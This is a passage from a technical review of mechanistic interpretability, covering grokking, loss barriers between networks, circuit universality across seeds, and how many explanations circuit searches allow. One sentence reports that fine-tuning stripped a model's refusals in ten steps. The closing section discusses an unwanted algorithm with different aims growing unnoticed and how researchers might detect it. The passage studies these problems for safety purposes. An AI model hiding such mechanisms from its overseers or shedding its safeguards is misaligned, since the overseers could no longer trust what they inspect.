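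Some of the questions are factual:

- Whether the general circuit grows before test accuracy moves. It does in modular addition.
- Whether the loss on the straight line between the memorising network and the final one has a barrier. The progress measures follow the run itself, so they can't answer this.
- Whether circuits appear piece by piece or grow continuously. Estimates from single runs, taken at closely spaced checkpoints, would help here.
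- Whether training usually ends in the most degenerate region available. Cullen and colleagues' curves are consistent with this, but they list the link between Bayesian preference and gradient descent as an open problem.

The barriers in the planted-cue and BERT studies don't settle the dispute either, because they lie on straight lines and a training run can follow a curve.

### Two overlapping low-loss regions

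*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes grokking without referring to algorithms. One region of parameter space has low loss on the training examples, another has low loss on the validation examples, and the two partly overlap. A network that groks enters the training region first and reaches the overlap later, while one that only memorises stays outside the overlap.

The paper tests this by changing the training examples. In the ordinary experiment, the training set is a random half of the 9,409 pairs, so it usually contains at least one of a + b and b + a. In the altered version, both orders always go into the same half. The training set is the same size but covers only 50% of the distinct sums, counting a + b and b + a as one, compared with about 75% before. None of ten runs grokked with this split. As the researchers let more sums have their two orders in different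 halves, grokking returned once coverage reached 65% to 68%. Shrinking an ordinary random training set gave a similar coverage threshold, between 64% and 70%.

The result shows how much grokking depends on the data, but it is less clear that misalignment causes it. Before a network groks, its training loss is low and its validation loss is high, so by definition it is in the low-loss region for training but not the one for validation. Calling the regions misaligned restates this fact without explaining why training eventually moves the network into their overlap. The altered split makes an explanation more necessary. A network that adds correctly fits any training half, so the general solution was still in the training region, but the runs did not reach it.

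The paper's evidence that these regions are connected is the set of low-loss paths between independently trained networks described earlier. The search for these paths used all 9,409 pairs, and every network on a path gets at most 14 pairs wrong, so a network that had only memorised half the table could not lie on one.

These paths therefore connect one general solution to another, while the grokking run connects a memorising solution to a general one. If both results hold widely, each run would link its memorising network to its final network, and the paths would link the final networks to one another, so all these networks would lie in one connected region of low training loss. That is still a conjecture. The search trains the networks along the path on the full table, so some may have memorised parts of it instead of using the general algorithm, and the paper does not check which method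 they use.

### Larger models

Beyond modular addition, this account seems to fit fine-tuning on small datasets better than large-scale pretraining. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has roughly 226,000 weights and about 3,830 training examples, or around 59 weights per example, which leaves plenty of room for two complete solutions to coexist. The billion-parameter OLMo-1B, in contrast, trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight. It can't memorise most of its data, and its training loss never reaches a floor where several algorithms do equally well. A better algorithm would normally lower the loss as it formed, so the model would not be moving between solutions of equal loss. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the grokking experiments because a large model can often fit such a dataset in several ways.

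Even in small networks, the general circuit may not always grow unseen before test accuracy jumps. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared modular addition with a physics task in which a network judges whether a grid of tiny magnets is ordered or disordered. They found hidden progress before the jump in modular addition but none in the physics task. Either the second network changed its method more suddenly, or their measures, which they had to design by hand for each task, missed the progress. They also found that networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily ended up with the same features, so a long period of memorisation need not lead to a different final algorithm.

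A trained network can also go back to memorising when training continues on a smaller dataset. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes this "ungrokking" and attributes it to a change in the landscape. Fine-tuning also changes the data, so a path along which the loss is level for one dataset may not be level for the next.

Larger models are hard to test mainly because restricted and excluded loss require detailed knowledge of the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find a single circuit in a one-layer network, and a large model has many circuits, most of them unidentified. They suggest looking for progress measures that don't depend on the task, and add that their own measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

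## What basin membership tells an interpretability researcher

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers, usually by finding the circuits responsible. The work is slow, and the resulting explanation describes a single setting of the weights. It may not hold for a second network trained by the same recipe, or for the first one after fine-tuning. Measuring the loss at a few points on the straight line between the two networks' weights is much quicker than reverse-engineering the other network, so it would be useful if researchers could tell from basin membership whether the explanation still holds.

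### Carrying an explanation over to another run

According to the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. In the strong version, the same circuits recur in detail. In the weak version, networks share general types of solution but may implement them differently. The modular addition networks fit the weak version because they all use waves, but at different frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others.

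Without universality, researchers would have to start again with every new model. But an explanation of one model's weights would still be valuable, because millions of people can use copies of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore seems to go too far when it argues that efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without universality.

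*Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists in a network trained from another seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this for single attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for each smaller configuration and 5 for each one the size of GPT-2 Small. For each head in one network, they recorded which positions it attended to on 100 prompts and found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other networks.

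In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 (a perfect match) in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least consistent in most deeper models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

Part of this dip may come from the measure. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so a head there can easily have a close match in another network even if the two do different jobs. Bali and colleagues' score doesn't correct for such chance matches. An earlier study of GPT-2 neurons by Gurnee and colleagues did, by subtracting the best match among randomly rotated neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that chance matches may become closer in larger models, in which case the correction would make their neurons look less universal than they are.

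Several results suggest that networks can reach similar intermediate results through different components:

- Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more consistent across seeds than the heads that write to it, although they used a different similarity measure for each.
- *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features from different seeds match once one network's internal coordinates are rotated, both in a two-layer transformer and in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.
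- *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how nine small Pythia models, differing only in their seeds, tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The heads most responsible were in different layers in different models.
- Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite work by Tigges and colleagues on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed.

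This evidence mostly supports the weak version. A description of the algorithm may well hold for another run, but a claim like "the third head in layer five does this" probably won't. None of these studies measured barriers, but networks from different seeds usually have a barrier between them before alignment, so a shared basin can't be necessary for a general description of the algorithm to carry over.

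A researcher may learn more about a circuit's location from a missing barrier. Averaging two networks' weights usually works only if neurons in the same position have similar functions, unless the networks are very wide. So if there is no barrier before the neurons are aligned, a researcher has some reason to look for a circuit known from the first network in the same place in the second.

### Reading a barrier

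A barrier test between two models has four possible outcomes, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Straight line | Mechanisms | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Different | Networks that rely on a simple and a complex feature | Assuming that the different mechanisms caused the barrier |
| Barrier | Same | The \|x\| network and its swapped copy | Reporting a difference that doesn't exist |
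| No barrier | Different | The linear models (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Missing a real difference |
| No barrier | Same | Two networks that rely on the same simple feature | Assuming that every detail of an explanation carries over |

False alarms are probably the most common of these errors, because independent runs often have a barrier between them. Alignment helps only if it finds a good match. Li and Shen found high or low barriers between the same two Pythia models depending on the alignment method, although the way the models computed their answers did not change.

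If the conjecture linking barriers to mechanisms were true and the alignment were perfect, a barrier between two networks would mean that they use different mechanisms, but two networks with no barrier between them could still use different mechanisms.

The test's usefulness also depends on how often models differ in mechanism, and on how often a barrier separates pairs that differ and pairs that don't. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of models differ in mechanism, and that a barrier separates 16 of those pairs and 24 of the other 80. Then 40% of the pairs with a barrier differ in mechanism, compared with 7% of the pairs without one. In this example, the absence of a barrier would be fairly good evidence that two models share a mechanism, while a barrier would only be a reason to look more closely. Nobody has measured these rates for realistic networks. The BERT clusters suggest that barriers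 carry some information about a model's rule, though RoBERTa formed no clear clusters.

A researcher who already suspects two particular rules can check for them more quickly and reliably by running both models on inputs where the rules disagree than by using the barrier test. The barrier test is more useful when nobody knows what difference to look for, because it needs no hypothesis. For example, it could help a researcher decide which of a hundred fine-tuned models to examine first.

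### Fine-tuning that stays in the same basin

Suppose a developer has examined a model, fine-tuned it, and found no barrier on the original data between the old and new weights. Both versions started with the same neuron order, so reordered neurons are less of a concern than between independent runs. The best evidence that the old mechanism survives comes from Lubana and colleagues' image networks, which kept following the planted cue when they stayed in the same basin. However, the low learning rate may explain both why they stayed in the basin and why they kept following the cue.

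A mechanism can also change within a linear basin. In the linear model with two identical features, fine-tuning could gradually replace one feature with the other. The first feature contributes 90% of the answer when the weights are (0.9, 0.1), but only 10% when they are (0.1, 0.9). The distance the weights have moved therefore matters, as well as whether they have crossed a barrier.

Two networks can also be close in parameter space and still behave differently. Chen and colleagues removed a model's refusals with only ten steps of fine-tuning. They did not test for a loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned models, but a loss measured on ordinary text could easily fail to reflect this change, because ordinary text contains few harmful requests.

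Even if the old mechanism survives, it may no longer be the only one, since the image networks that kept following the cue also learned to recognise clean pictures. The absence of a barrier is therefore moderate evidence that the old mechanism is still there, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned no others. Repeating the original interventions on the fine-tuned model is safer. For instance, a researcher can remove the known circuit and check whether the model's answers change as much as before. This takes far less work than finding the circuit did, because the researcher already knows where to look.

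### Several explanations of one network

So far, different explanations have meant different networks. But the usual tests can also accept several explanations of one network whose weights never change.

For example, take a network that receives two bits, a and b, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. Two ReLU neurons can compute it as

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

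which checks whether either bit is on without the other. Another two neurons can compute it as

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

which checks that at least one bit is on but not both. Suppose a network contains all four neurons, adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. Either pair alone gives every correct answer, so a researcher who finds one pair has a circuit that passes the test and may never notice the other.

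A single neuron can also have more than one interpretation. For the four possible pairs of binary inputs a and b, the neuron max(0, a + b) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. It computes OR if any positive value counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The rest of the network doesn't always rule out one of these interpretations.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every combination of its neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that could each give all the right answers on their own. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

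They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. They looked for places in the network where changing a value had the same effect as changing an intermediate step of the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, with 159 possible placements in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced this number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

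They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be acceptable if an explanation only needs to predict a model's behaviour and show how to change it. If there has to be a single explanation, preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right, since a very different circuit may have just one more neuron. The huge counts also somewhat exaggerate the conflict between explanations. In the example with four neurons, the network contains both circuits, and calling either one the whole mechanism would be a mistake.

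### Structural differences without different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" they should predict D. The researchers built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, plus a control group, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits. The search keeps only the connections whose removal would noticeably change the output.

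Circuits for common and rare words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches within the same frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% of their connections on average, compared with 37% for two from different bands.

These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

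A control experiment showed that the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, depending on a cue in the prompt. In the six networks that clearly used separate components for these two rules, circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

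Researchers studying universality therefore need to repeat the circuit search on each network before they compare networks. If circuits from networks trained with two different seeds share 40% of their connections, that is no evidence that the networks differ, because two searches of the same network can overlap just as little.

Two circuits can also differ because a network handles some inputs differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of versions of the same task. Within one model, the circuit for one version often failed on another. The Pythia result shows that circuits can differ in structure without the difference mattering, but it doesn't show that this is always the case.

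### When the analyst's choices change the answer

The Pythia study kept the search method fixed, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied it on a single task in GPT-2 Small. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". An analyst looking for the responsible circuit must make choices such as how to disable a component and how to score a circuit. Mahale crossed seven such choices, using only options from published work, and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator.

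Statements from two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, 41% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The second most common, 28% of the total, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and recorded only which part of the network they pointed to, the statements disagreed 27% of the time.

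Changing the search's random seed, which determined the prompts, made almost no difference. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also repeated one search with three seeds and found overlaps of 80% to 100%. Finer descriptions seem less repeatable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared five searches on a protein model. Of the 180 attention heads found in any search, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. A result that holds across seeds can still depend heavily on the method.

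Mahale also argues that such circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, since interchangeable circuits should tend to fail on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes. Circuits that barely do the task can't show whether accurate ones share a mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, but at that accuracy kappa depends on the few examples the circuits got wrong.

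Both studies may be right about what they tested. Using different words left the copying mechanism unchanged, while different methods of analysis can pick out different parts of a network. Neither result is evidence about whether retraining would produce a different algorithm.

### Neuron groups in pretrained models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The correct answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. In this example, Yavuz ran the model on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the values of 12 selected neurons into its run on the full question. After such copying, the model's response began with the intermediate answer on 9 of 11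 questions for a Qwen model, 9 of 11 for a Llama model and 8 of 10 for a Gemma model. Copying the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed Qwen's preferred answer, either of two non-overlapping subsets could change it alone. The same was true of 7 of 10 questions for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

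These subsets needn't be separate mechanisms. Suppose six neurons each lower the model's preference for the correct answer by 1. If that preference is 2.5, any three neurons can overturn it, so the first three and the last three both work. If it is 3.5, it takes four, and any two sets of four out of six must overlap. Yavuz found the same pattern, with non-overlapping subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of 13 where it was more confident. However, the study is small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the data.

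Another experiment shows that a group of neurons can seem to explain a behavior when it doesn't. Setting 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

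### Could an unwanted algorithm grow unnoticed?

In the grokking experiments, a general circuit grew for thousands of epochs while memorisation still determined the network's answers. This suggests a concern for AI safety, because a model's outputs might come mainly from an algorithm that its developers have examined and approved while training slowly builds another with different aims. Someone inspecting the model might dismiss the early signs as noise. For example, a neuron that seems to distinguish cats from dogs might have 2% of its activity unrelated to that distinction. If the second algorithm fitted the training objective better, it could eventually replace the first, even if the first had seemed to sit in a wide and stable basin.

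The grokking results show that this is possible, but they also imply a limit on how hidden such an algorithm could be. A circuit with no effect on the outputs receives no gradient from the loss, and weight decay shrinks it. To keep growing, it must usually already improve the model's answers a little or do the same job with smaller weights, so removing it would have some measurable effect. Developers could therefore still influence which algorithm the network learns, by making the one they want fit the data with the smallest weights.

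Researchers have measured several circuits as they formed, using restricted and excluded loss in the case of modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes similar work on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. By holding parts of the network's computation fixed, researchers traced the heads' apparently sudden appearance during training to three smaller circuits that had each been developing gradually.

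In these cases, however, the researchers knew which circuit they were looking for, which some broader methods don't require. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how strongly the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of text at successive stages of training, and found similar large-scale structure in four seeds. But it could not explain some differences between the seeds, and an unwanted algorithm might look like one of those.

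Researchers can also establish warning signs in advance. *Position* describes a study that trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Developers could use such links to decide what to watch for, but only for kinds of behaviour that someone has already studied.

Even if a harmless circuit reproduces all of a model's answers on a test set, the same weights may still contain a second circuit, like the second pair of XOR neurons. Researchers therefore also need to check what the model can still do without the circuit they found. In the Pythia models, accuracy on the copying task fell to nearly zero after the circuit was removed, which is good evidence that no complete backup was active for that task. This test would not detect a circuit that acts only on other inputs.

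So far, researchers have shown that they can follow an emerging circuit once they know what it does. A harder test would be to train a network in which a second algorithm develops slowly, and ask a team that has not been told what the algorithm is to find it before it affects the network's answers.
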